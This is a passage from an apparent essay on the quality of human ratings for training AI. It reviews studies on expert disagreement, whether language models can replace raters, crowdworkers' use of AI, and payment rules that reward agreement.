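| Local students chosen for good results in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-described experts did no better than the other crowdworkers. Hartmann had taken "English language" on the recruitment site to mean linguistics, but people could easily have ticked it because they speak English well. The students, who were chosen by their grades, did better even though English was their second language and everyone else's first. But there were only seven students, two of whom had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Hartmann's results are therefore stronger evidence that the self-description was useless than that choosing people by their grades works.

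Raters can also be marked wrong for using what they know. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many raters called them generic, apparently because they applied grammar rules they already knew. Hartmann decided that the instructions were inconsistent and revised them. Judged only against the original answer key, these raters would have looked careless.

A rater can know the subject and still misunderstand the task. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), students marked the opinions that German restaurant reviews expressed about food, service and other topics. Two of them labelled every topic that a sentence did not mention as neutral instead of leaving it blank. A few practice items from the task would have caught this mistake, but a quiz about restaurants would not have.

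### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found little agreement even among three certified psychiatrists. The researchers wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems ranging from mild to severe, and collected 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute session practicing with the scales, each psychiatrist independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

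| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

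The intraclass correlation for all the factors together was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between responses. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor.

These figures can be low even when raters' judgments don't conflict much. If four capable models all give fairly good answers, even small disagreements make up a large share of the variation. Some raters may also use the scale more strictly than others. Psychiatrist A gave an average score of 4.19, B 3.76 and C 3.64. On boundaries, A averaged 3.82 and C 2.13.

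Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha on boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, others systematically scored low. But differences in strictness alone could produce a negative alpha. If one rater gave every response a 4, another a 3 and the third a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though none of them was reacting against the others. The intraclass correlation on boundaries was slightly positive, which is also evidence against opposite judgments.

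A constant difference in strictness between raters doesn't affect training on comparisons, because each rater is equally strict with both responses. The psychiatrists might therefore agree more often when choosing between two responses than their scores suggest, but the study did not ask them to choose.

The disagreement was greatest on some of the most dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for each response lay from their average. The mean distance was 0.598 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest was 0.461, for ADHD. The paper's summary ranks suicide and self-harm first, but the figure for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

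For scale, scores of 4, 4 and 3 have an average distance of 0.44 from their mean, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 have an average distance of 0.67. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but much smaller than one point on the scale.

### Three clinical outlooks

Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and generally passed responses that avoided harm even if they did little else. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, since someone who gets a safe but cold answer may close the chat and not try again. C emphasized cultural context and wanted responses to state the limits of AI explicitly.

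The outlooks help explain the scores on boundaries. C gave high marks only to responses that reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, was responding. Few did, so C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%). For A, it was enough that a response suggested professional help and did not present itself as therapy.

The paper's account of C is less clear on harm. C's average scores were 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that C saw the most danger. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every factor, which would mean C saw the least. The scores therefore don't establish that C was strict on every factor.

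### Private knowledge or the prior of a school

A crowdworker could not have guessed C's rule about disclaimers, so a developer would learn something new from C's first few scores. After that, the developer could predict a 2 for every response and be right 92% of the time. In that respect the outlook works like a prior shared within one professional school.

Two psychiatrists from the same school may share a prior about disclaimers. If a language model's answers don't depend on whether a response includes disclaimers, conditioning on those answers would not remove the prior. The psychiatrists' agreement would then look like private knowledge, as it would if they shared a preference for long responses.

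But an outlook can also contain first-hand knowledge. A and C could agree that a response has no disclaimer and still disagree about whether it needs one. That disagreement is partly about values and partly about predictions of what patients will do. C worries that isolated users have nobody else to consult, and B expects people to leave when an answer feels cold. B and C may have learned this from years of practice, and a developer could check it by studying what users do next.

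A score of 2 on boundaries contains none of C's reasoning, so C's explanation is more useful to a developer than another hundred of C's scores. The nurse's explanation is also more useful than more scores, because the reason for rejecting breakfast with alendronate applies to every later question about taking the drug.

### What three raters can establish

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof. It shows that certified psychiatrists with the same instructions can score the same responses very differently, but not how common such disagreement is or how many outlooks psychiatry contains. The researchers chose the three psychiatrists for their different specialties and theoretical orientations, so finding three different outlooks is less surprising than it would be in a random sample.

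The study also had only one psychiatrist for each school, so it can't separate the school's view from one person's habits. That would take several psychiatrists from each school, who should agree more with each other than with the other groups if the school shapes their ratings. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the study doesn't show how much of the disagreement was noise. The researchers did the interviews after the ratings and analyzed them specifically to explain the patterns they had found, which makes it easy to see a coherent philosophy in what may partly be inconsistency.

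Other clinicians have disagreed about such responses. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 licensed mental health clinicians rated how chatbots handled simulated users at risk of suicide. Their ratings matched 48% of the time on how well the chatbot detected the risk and 36% of the time on whether it acted appropriately. According to the paper, they had only limited training in using the rating scale.

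A much larger dataset suggests that doctors' personal standards matter less on narrower questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response to a health question met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%.

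This is evidence against a broad divide between strict and lenient doctors, but the doctors could still differ in outlook. A doctor who is strict about disclaimers and lenient about warmth might look average overall. That pattern would fall within the remaining 81.8% of the variation, along with noise and real differences in quality between responses. Most cases had only two judgments, so these three sources of variation are hard to separate.

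Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. One possible reason, which Psychiatrist B gave in the interviews, is that two raters may imagine different patients when they read the same response. Some expert disagreement may therefore come from guessing about the user, which a developer could reduce by including the missing details. But the effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

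### What experts can put into words

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their outlook before they start rating. This assumes that people can describe how they judge. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. Nine experts in language technology and IT had scored AI-generated business proposals based on patents, and the researchers tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores.

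Researchers first edited the model using only a description of each expert's background, then added the expert's own account of their criteria. Adding the criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for one. In the worst case, the share of scores it matched exactly fell from 31.7% to 18.3%.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on tacit knowledge, which they can use but not fully explain. Alternatively, the experts may have been rationalizing, since they described their criteria after scoring the proposals. The editing method was also designed to insert facts into a model, and a small model from 2024 may not be able to apply a description of someone's judgment.

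The experts' scores weren't stable either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, 37.5% had risen by a point and 25% had fallen by a point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample could have been as small as eight scores. If experts generally repeat only about 37.5% of their scores, even a model with a perfect account of an expert's criteria would not match most of that expert's scores exactly.

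The model matched 33% to 36% of scores for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4% to 10% for competitive advantage, need and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the last three require outside knowledge or value judgments. Market size doesn't fit that explanation well, since a proposal's text seldom shows how many people would buy the product. An accuracy of 4% is also worse than random guessing on a ten-point scale, so the model may have kept giving scores that these experts rarely used.

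### Knowledge from life

Some first-hand knowledge does not come from a course or profession, as when the participant from Sabah explained why 1963 matters there. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 45,000 labels from 1,484 people and concluded that raters' backgrounds and life experiences affect how they label text. However, a difference in how two groups label text does not show that one group knows more.

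*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) covers a subject on which life experience should matter. The researchers recruited 110 disabled people to read short stories, written by GPT-4o, about a character with a disability like their own. The participants marked wording they found ableist, explained the problem and suggested a correction. More than 100 other disabled people then compared their comments with GPT-4o's.

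The second group agreed with the human and AI comments equally but significantly preferred the AI's, which they found more consistent and accessible. They also valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human comments. Since they agreed with both equally, much of their preference may have been for presentation. The result also suggests that even a 2024 model could produce much of what disabled raters wrote about these stories, so the human comments may have added less new information than we might expect from people with first-hand experience.

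The study cannot show how much disability itself contributed, because both groups consisted of disabled people. The first group had prior training or coursework on disability or inclusion, and read a definition of ableism before starting. Some of what they knew may have come from the same published guidance used to train language models. A stronger test would give the same stories to disabled people without such training and to trained people without disabilities.

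Kumar and colleagues' support-seekers provide a better test of life experience, because they were asked how a reply had made them feel, which they knew first-hand. But they could not speak for everyone in a similar situation. In one of Smith and colleagues' stories, a blind woman named Emily feels "a sense of accomplishment" as her coffee brews. A third of participants considered the sentence ableist, with objections such as excessive praise and low expectations, and the rest did not.

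## How much of a rating a language model can predict

GPT-4o could write much of what disabled raters wrote about ableist language. If a model can produce the same rating as a person, the developer has less reason to pay the person for it.

### The substitution test

The simplest check compares the model with a second rater. If both match the first rater's labels equally often, the developer could replace the second rater with the model without lowering agreement.

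*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human raters. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or the missing rater better matches the remaining raters. The model gets a small allowance because its labels are cheaper, and it passes if it does at least as well as half of the raters. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting. The exception was the dataset most like RLHF work, in which experts compared two chatbot conversations.

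That version needs the same raters to label all the items, which rarely happens with preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

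One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations when told to reason step by step, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. On MultiPref, agreement among three human labels, measured by alpha, was 0.28. Replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.24. So Gemini agreed with MultiPref's raters somewhat better than they agreed with one another.

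### Why passing is not proof

Calderon and colleagues prove that when raters choose from fixed options, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible score on their test. If most raters prefer the kind but wrong answer about alendronate, that judge picks it too. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the model shares with the raters.

Hiring better raters doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose two nurses judge 1,000 drug questions, each picking the better response 90% of the time and making mistakes independently. The obvious choice is right on 950 questions and wrong on 50, and a model always makes the obvious choice. The nurses agree with each other 82% of the time. The model agrees with each nurse

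0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

or 86% of the time, so it passes. It is also more accurate than either nurse, at 95% against 90%. Yet it gets all 50 of the unusual questions wrong, and each nurse gets about 45 of them right.

The nurses' labels are still useful, mainly where they contradict the model. A single nurse would contradict it on about 140 questions and be right on 45 of them. The two nurses would both contradict it on the same 50 or so questions and be right on 40. A developer who looked only at overall agreement would miss this. Conditioning on the model's labels would show that the nurses share some information those labels don't contain.

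A model can also match a mixed group of raters but not a smaller group within it. In DICES, the safety dataset with information about its raters, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew labels from all raters. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

When there is an answer key, passing seems to go with accuracy. On a set of labelled photographs, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people labelled those photographs correctly 94% of the time, so there were few human errors that a model could also have made.

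### Models and trained coders

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no labelling task, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes, from each of 14 political science papers. The three, all PhD students trained in political science, labelled 100 texts per task. Thirteen models labelled the same texts from the same written instructions.

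The models agreed with the coders about as much as the coders agreed with one another. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the coders' alpha was 0.28, and those same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The researchers also recruited 165 crowdworkers to label 20 texts each. The crowdworkers agreed with the coders less than the models did on both groups of tasks.

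People and models also had trouble with the same texts. The researchers held out one coder at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. On the higher-agreement tasks, models matched the held-out coder about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. With three coders and two possible labels, the held-out coder must be in the majority when the other two disagree, so the models matched the majority in about two-thirds of split decisions.

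Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to ambiguous texts and instructions. Rewriting the instructions for one task raised the coders' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64 and brought several models close to the same level, which supports that view. But the design left little room for private knowledge. The coders could not consult outside information or discuss hard cases, and they had to apply a written rule that the models had too. The result is good evidence that models can replace people at applying a shared rule, but much weaker evidence about questions that require knowledge the instructions leave out.

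### Dietitians and psychologists

An older study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found a clear gap on such questions. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of responses to 25 prompts in their own field. GPT-4 and ten lay raters per field judged the same pairs.

| Agreement on which response was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
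|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay raters with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 failed the substitution test for experts but predicted lay raters much better. The experts' reasons suggest that private knowledge caused some of the gap. One dietitian rejected a response for a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and a psychologist called another harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often missed such problems and mostly repeated details from the responses. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while experts often wanted something short that a patient could follow.

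The GPT-4 figures are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if each of the 25 prompts counted once. If so, the gap between experts and lay raters comes from only four or five prompts per field. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, which may well recognize more of these errors. The study is best read as an example of how a model could match lay raters well and experts badly, not as an estimate of today's gap.

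### Choosing which items need a person

A developer can split the labeling of a dataset between people and a language model. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces HyPER, a system that chooses which items go to each. It predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mix of human and model labels, then searches for the mix with the highest predicted performance. The researchers trained the predictor on MultiPref, where each item has both kinds of label.

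This approach measures the value of a human label by how much it improves the reward model, not by whether it matches another label. Reward models trained on the chosen mix of human and model labels scored 7–13% better on RewardBench, a test of reward models, than those trained on either alone. The advantage also appeared on other preference datasets, but was only 2–3% when the reward model had to pick the best of several answers on other benchmarks.

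The mix of human and model labels beat human labels alone, so on some items a model's label was more useful for training than a person's. The model may have been right more often on those items, or its labels may have been less noisy. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

However, these features of the prompt don't indicate who knows the answer. The alendronate question is short and sounds harmless, so a router that relied on complexity and safety might well leave it to the model. Even if the router sent the question to a person, that person could be the crowdworker who has never read the leaflet.

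### Training on a model's own labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, left out human labels altogether. Their method asks a base model to label a dataset so that the labels fit together. It gives each possible set of labels a score:

score = a × Σ log P(label i | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the base model can predict each label from the other labels, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea, such as helpfulness. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. The weight a sets the balance between the two terms.

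The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the base model labels one more item, or relabels an old one, using the current labels as examples. The method then repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, more often early in the search. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it produced.

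One test used Alpaca, a dataset of paired responses judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained on its own labels chose the response that won a majority vote of four people 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% after training on human labels and 65.2% after training on GPT-4o's. Each human training label came from one person. The base model therefore already contained enough of the shared prior to predict a group's verdict slightly better than it could after training on individual raters' labels. Because the test used the majority vote as the correct answer, it would have counted a rater who correctly disagreed with the majority as wrong.

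The researchers also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model trained only on such self-generated labels and the other using a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored equally well on average. The first did better at chat and safety, and the second at mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus assigned the scores, which may not reflect what users want.

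The method failed when the right answer depended on something only the rater knew. The researchers invented a rater who prefers any poem containing the word "sun", and the model's own labels predicted that rater's choices no better than guessing. The method would also fail on any standard other than taste that the model does not already associate with the task.

The alendronate question is less clear-cut. Advice about taking the drug is widely published, so a large base model was probably trained on it, but the model might label answers by tone and layout instead of using that advice. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats such methods as a search for the set of behaviors with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model. A correct label is therefore at a disadvantage if it doesn't fit the rest of the set.

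In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of labelling without human help in cases where another feature stands out more than truth. One was similar to Wen and colleagues' method but needs less computation. When prompted to identify factually correct political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On mathematics problems, performance fell when a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, whether or not that solution was right.

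No method was reliable, and combining methods helped only partly. Most of these experiments used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and truth might be more salient in a stronger model. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a model's labels are correct because they are consistent.

### Raters who use language models

Comparing models with people is informative only if the people did the work themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33–46% of crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarize a text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at around 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use models and making models harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Summaries written with a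 model's help were good but resembled one another.

Newer estimates of how many participants use language models depend heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms, with about 50 people on each, and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk as using language models. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or operating several accounts.

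Self-reported AI use is similarly low on Prolific. In a June 2026 survey of 1,201 German residents, *Hybrid Panels* (2026) found that 6% said they used AI to write or choose answers, while 73% said they didn't use it at all. People may underreport AI use because they could lose their accounts for it.

The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), avoids this problem by matching ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users with records of 712,930 tasks they had submitted on Prolific. It concludes that assisted submissions are uncommon, although researchers routinely approve them. The study may have missed some assistance because ChatGPT histories don't show the use of other chatbots.

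Even a moderate amount of copying can distort the substitution test. Suppose raters agree with one another 73% of the time when they judge for themselves and with a model 60% of the time, roughly as the psychologists did. If a share c of raters submit the model's answers as their own, the measured agreement becomes

rater with model: c + (1 − c) × 0.60

rater with rater: c² + 2c(1 − c) × 0.60 + (1 − c)² × 0.73

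With c at 0.30, the model agrees with raters 72% of the time and raters agree with one another 70% of the time, so a model that was 13 points behind now looks slightly better than a second rater. With c at 0.08, the figures are 63% and 71%, which narrows the gap to 8 points. Copying at the level of the Prolific estimates would therefore do limited damage, but we might learn little from Mechanical Turk data about what people think.

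### How a suggestion shifts a label

Raters can also drift towards a model's view without copying anything, when the developer shows them the model's answer to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* In the main part of the experiment, workers chose from 20 themes to describe what New Yorkers had said in conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination. Some saw themes GPT-4 had suggested, and others saw no suggestions. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

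Without suggestions, the group chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, it chose 81–87% of them, depending on how the software displayed the suggestions. Telling people the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five people chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, so a developer who judged quality by agreement would have thought the labels had improved.

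The crowdworkers felt more confident with suggestions but took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt instead of 54, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often either way, which suggests that they were still reading the excerpts.

The shift changed what the data appeared to show. People working alone found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. GPT-4 also seemed much more accurate when the researchers tested it against labels it had influenced. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

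Some of the changes may have been corrections, since GPT-4 could have noticed themes that tired or hurried people missed. There was no answer key to check this against, and the developer loses the independent judgment needed to find out. Schroeder and colleagues tested only crowdworkers on a subjective task, and suggest that specialists may be more willing to reject a suggestion. For example, a nurse who saw that a model had chosen the breakfast advice might overrule it at once, even though the same information would give the crowdworker another reason to agree.

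## Why paying raters for agreement can reward the typical answer

A suggestion on the screen can pull raters towards the expected answer. Pay can too, because a requester who doesn't know the right answer often judges raters by whether they agree with someone else.

### How requesters check raters

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters can restrict a job to workers with a good record. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, required more than 100 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%, which they call common qualifications. A worker whose task is rejected can therefore lose future jobs as well as the fee. If a requester approves only work that matches the majority, a few correct but unusual answers could push someone below the required approval rate. OpenAI also considered agreement when hiring its InstructGPT contractors, choosing them partly by how closely their rankings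 of responses matched those of its researchers.

Requesters also plant questions whose answers they already know, and drop raters who miss too many. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that these questions are expensive, and sometimes impossible to write when the judgment is subjective. The questions also reward knowledge only if the person who wrote the answer key had it. If that person believed alendronate should be taken with breakfast, the nurse would fail the question and the crowdworker would pass.

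Some schemes pay raters directly for agreement. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) traces the idea to a 2004 computer game in which two strangers described the same picture and scored if their descriptions matched. The game was a cheap way to label images, but a player who recognized an Iberian lynx did better to type "lynx", because the other player probably wouldn't know the species.

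### A rater who expects to be outvoted

Kong and Schoenebeck give a sharper example, in which the expected answer is wrong. When asked which US state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida. The answer is Maine, but someone who knows this and is paid for matching others has an incentive to say Florida.

Suppose a platform pays raters 10 cents each time they match a randomly chosen peer, and each crowdworker has a 70% chance of picking the wrong answer to a question about alendronate. A nurse matched with a crowdworker earns an average of 3 cents for reporting the right answer and 7 cents for reporting the wrong one. If other nurses pick the right answer 90% of the time, honesty pays the nurse more only when nurses make up more than a third of the peers. Below that share, the nurse has to choose between honesty and higher pay, while the typical crowdworker's honest answer is also the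 one that pays more.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) states that paying for agreement rewards honesty if, whatever a rater has seen, a peer is more likely to have seen the same thing than any one alternative. Raters who hold the common view meet this condition, but those with uncommon knowledge often don't.

### Two graders and an essay

Paying for agreement can also reward careful work poorly when no rater has special knowledge. In Kong and Schoenebeck's essay example, each grader judges quality correctly with probability 0.7. Two graders who report quality agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If they report writing instead, which each judges correctly with probability 0.9, they agree with probability 0.82. If they report length, they always agree.

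Length is unrelated to quality in this example, so the best-paid report is also the least informative. It also takes the least effort. The faster graders need 1 unit of effort to check length, 2 to judge the writing and 5 to judge quality.

Writing matches quality in 80% of the essays, so a grader who reports only writing is right about quality 74% of the time, slightly more often than one who reads for quality. In the other 20%, such as a polished essay with a large conceptual error, the grader who reports writing is right about quality 10% of the time, compared with 70% for the one who reads for it. Those essays resemble the alendronate question, and a developer pays for careful raters mainly to get such cases right.

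### Turning a rating into a forecast

The peer prediction method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) is the classic attempt to fix agreement payments. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, illustrate it with the example of a camera. Buyers think there is a 0.7 probability that it is a good model. A good model pleases 80% of its buyers and a bad one 10%, so the probability that a buyer will be pleased is 0.59. A pleased buyer should raise their estimate for the next buyer to 0.76, and a disappointed one should lower it to 0.34.

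Each buyer reports only whether they liked the camera. The method converts the answer into the matching forecast, 0.76 or 0.34, and scores that forecast against another buyer's report. The score can be the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that report, plus a constant to keep payments from being negative. Such a scoring rule pays most, on average, for the forecast a person believes.

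Converting reports into forecasts protects raters who hold a minority view. Suppose a peer will approve a response with probability 0.9 if the rater privately approves of it, and 0.7 if the rater privately objects. If raters are paid for plain agreement, a rater who objects does better by reporting approval, which matches the peer 70% of the time instead of 30%. Under peer prediction, reporting an objection produces a 0.7 forecast that the peer will approve, which is what the rater believes, while reporting approval produces a forecast of 0.9. Honesty therefore has the higher expected logarithmic score, −0.61 compared with −0.76 for false approval.

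But the conversion works only if the requester knows these probabilities and all the raters share them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser suggested estimating them from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes object that if people gave those ratings honestly without the payments, the payments aren't needed, and if they didn't, the estimates are wrong. The nurse also doesn't share the crowd's probabilities, because the nurse knows which questions the crowd will get wrong.

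A second difficulty is that buyers can earn more by all giving the same answer than by all being honest. If all the camera's buyers say they were pleased, whatever they experienced, each earns about 1.16, compared with an average of about 0.84 if all are honest. Everyone saying they were pleased is an equilibrium, because no buyer gains by being the only one to answer differently, but the answers convey nothing about the camera.

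### What correcting for chance achieves

Correlated agreement, the rule behind the conditioned score described earlier, penalizes matches across different items, which removes the reward for always giving the same answer. The table shows the rule applied to the essay example, where half the essays are good, half are well written and half are long.

| What both graders report | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement across different essays | Score | Grade matches true quality |
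|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 50% | 0.08 | 70% |
| Writing | 82% | 50% | 0.32 | 74% |
| Length | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| "Good" every time | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |

Graders who call every essay good now earn nothing. Graders who report length still earn over six times as much as those who report quality, because length varies from essay to essay and both graders see the same differences. The formula can't distinguish this agreement about length from agreement about quality.

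### Why no formula can tell from the reports alone

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* proves that no payment rule can solve this problem if it uses only raters' reports and no advance knowledge of how their signals behave. Suppose careful reading produces one pattern of reports and glancing at an answer's length produces another, but in a second possible world the patterns are swapped. Because pay depends only on the reports, each pattern earns the same amount in both worlds. If the rule pays more for one pattern, it rewards glancing in the world where glancing produces that pattern. If it pays the same for both, raters still do better by glancing because it takes less effort.

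Despite this result, a crowd may not coordinate on length. Honest work can still pay best if careful readings agree often enough to make up for the extra effort, but the requester can't guarantee this through the payment rule. The proof also doesn't exclude payment rules that use outside information, such as a record of the cheap signal or some trusted ratings.

The paper itself recommends trusted ratings. The requester has someone reliable judge a random share of the items, pays raters for agreement with that person on those items, and pays a flat amount for the rest. If p is the share checked, careful work is worthwhile when

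p × (expected check reward for careful work − expected check reward for the cheap signal) > cost of the effort

Suppose careful raters are right 90% of the time, the trusted rater is always right, and the signal visible at a glance is unrelated to quality. With the same correction for chance as before, a check earns a careful rater 0.40 points on average and earns a rater who only glances nothing. If a point pays a dollar and careful judgment takes 4 cents' worth of effort per item, checking just over 10% of the items is enough to make careful judgment worth the effort.

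Paying raters for agreement with peers on the unchecked items works against the checks, because it rewards staying with the group. The paper proves that, under every such rule it examined, the requester needs at least as many checks as without these payments. In the same example, raters who all follow the low-effort signal would earn 50 cents on each unchecked item, while careful raters would earn 32 cents. The requester would have to check about 38% of the items before honest work paid better overall.

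According to the paper, an earlier version of the flat-pay scheme worked well over three years of student grading in a large class, where teaching assistants supplied the trusted grades. For drug questions, the trusted rater would have to be the nurse.

### An experiment with candy

Gao and colleagues tested whether people find the uninformative arrangements without talking to one another. In their online game, players took the role of children trick-or-treating at a house of unknown type. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player saw only their own candy and told a clown which kind they had received. The clown paid them according to how their claim compared with the other players'. Almost 2,000 people played, and most versions lasted 20 rounds.

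Under the first payment rule, two matching claims of M&M's paid $1.50, and honest players would have averaged $0.91. The share of games in which everyone kept claiming M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. A third of the players kept claiming M&M's from the start, another third switched to doing so, and about 15% were honest throughout.

The second rule, the closest the experiment comes to rating work, paid equally for matching on either candy. In 36% of those games, everyone ended up claiming gummy bears, which were only slightly more common, at 55%. In a survey afterwards, players said they chose gummy bears because others were more likely to have received them.

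Two other rules made such coordination harder or less profitable, and fewer players coordinated under them, but no game ended with everyone being honest. When players instead received a flat 90 cents per round regardless of what they reported, two-thirds of them told the truth in every round.

The experiment made gaming easier than most rating work does. Players read in the instructions that a false claim was acceptable, and their screen displayed the payment table and a summary of past claims. The flat-pay players also played alone, so the payment rule wasn't the only difference between the groups. But players learned which candy they had without effort. When an honest answer takes ten minutes of reading, flat pay gives a rater no reason to do the reading, and Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to such work.

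### Payment rules built for comparisons

Newer rules address preference labels more directly. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C. One rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first rater picks A, they gain 2 points when the second picks C over B and lose 2 when the third picks C over A. The reasoning is that if A is better than B, C should be more likely to beat B than to beat A. If the first rater picks B, the gains and losses are reversed.

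Chen and colleagues prove that a rater then does best by answering honestly if the other raters do. When all raters use the same strategy, honesty pays more than any other except reversing every answer, which pays the same. The proof assumes that raters are similar and that their choices are strongly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. It also assumes that raters have no reason to expect either response to win before they read them.

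To test the rule, the researchers applied it to existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 Japanese women of similar age and background. More than 75% of the women would have earned a positive payment with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The researchers deliberately chose people who were similar to each other, and they warn that the rule may fail when preferences are polarized. For example, someone who loves new gadgets might earn more by lying if their payment depends on a comparison with two people who distrust new gadgets.

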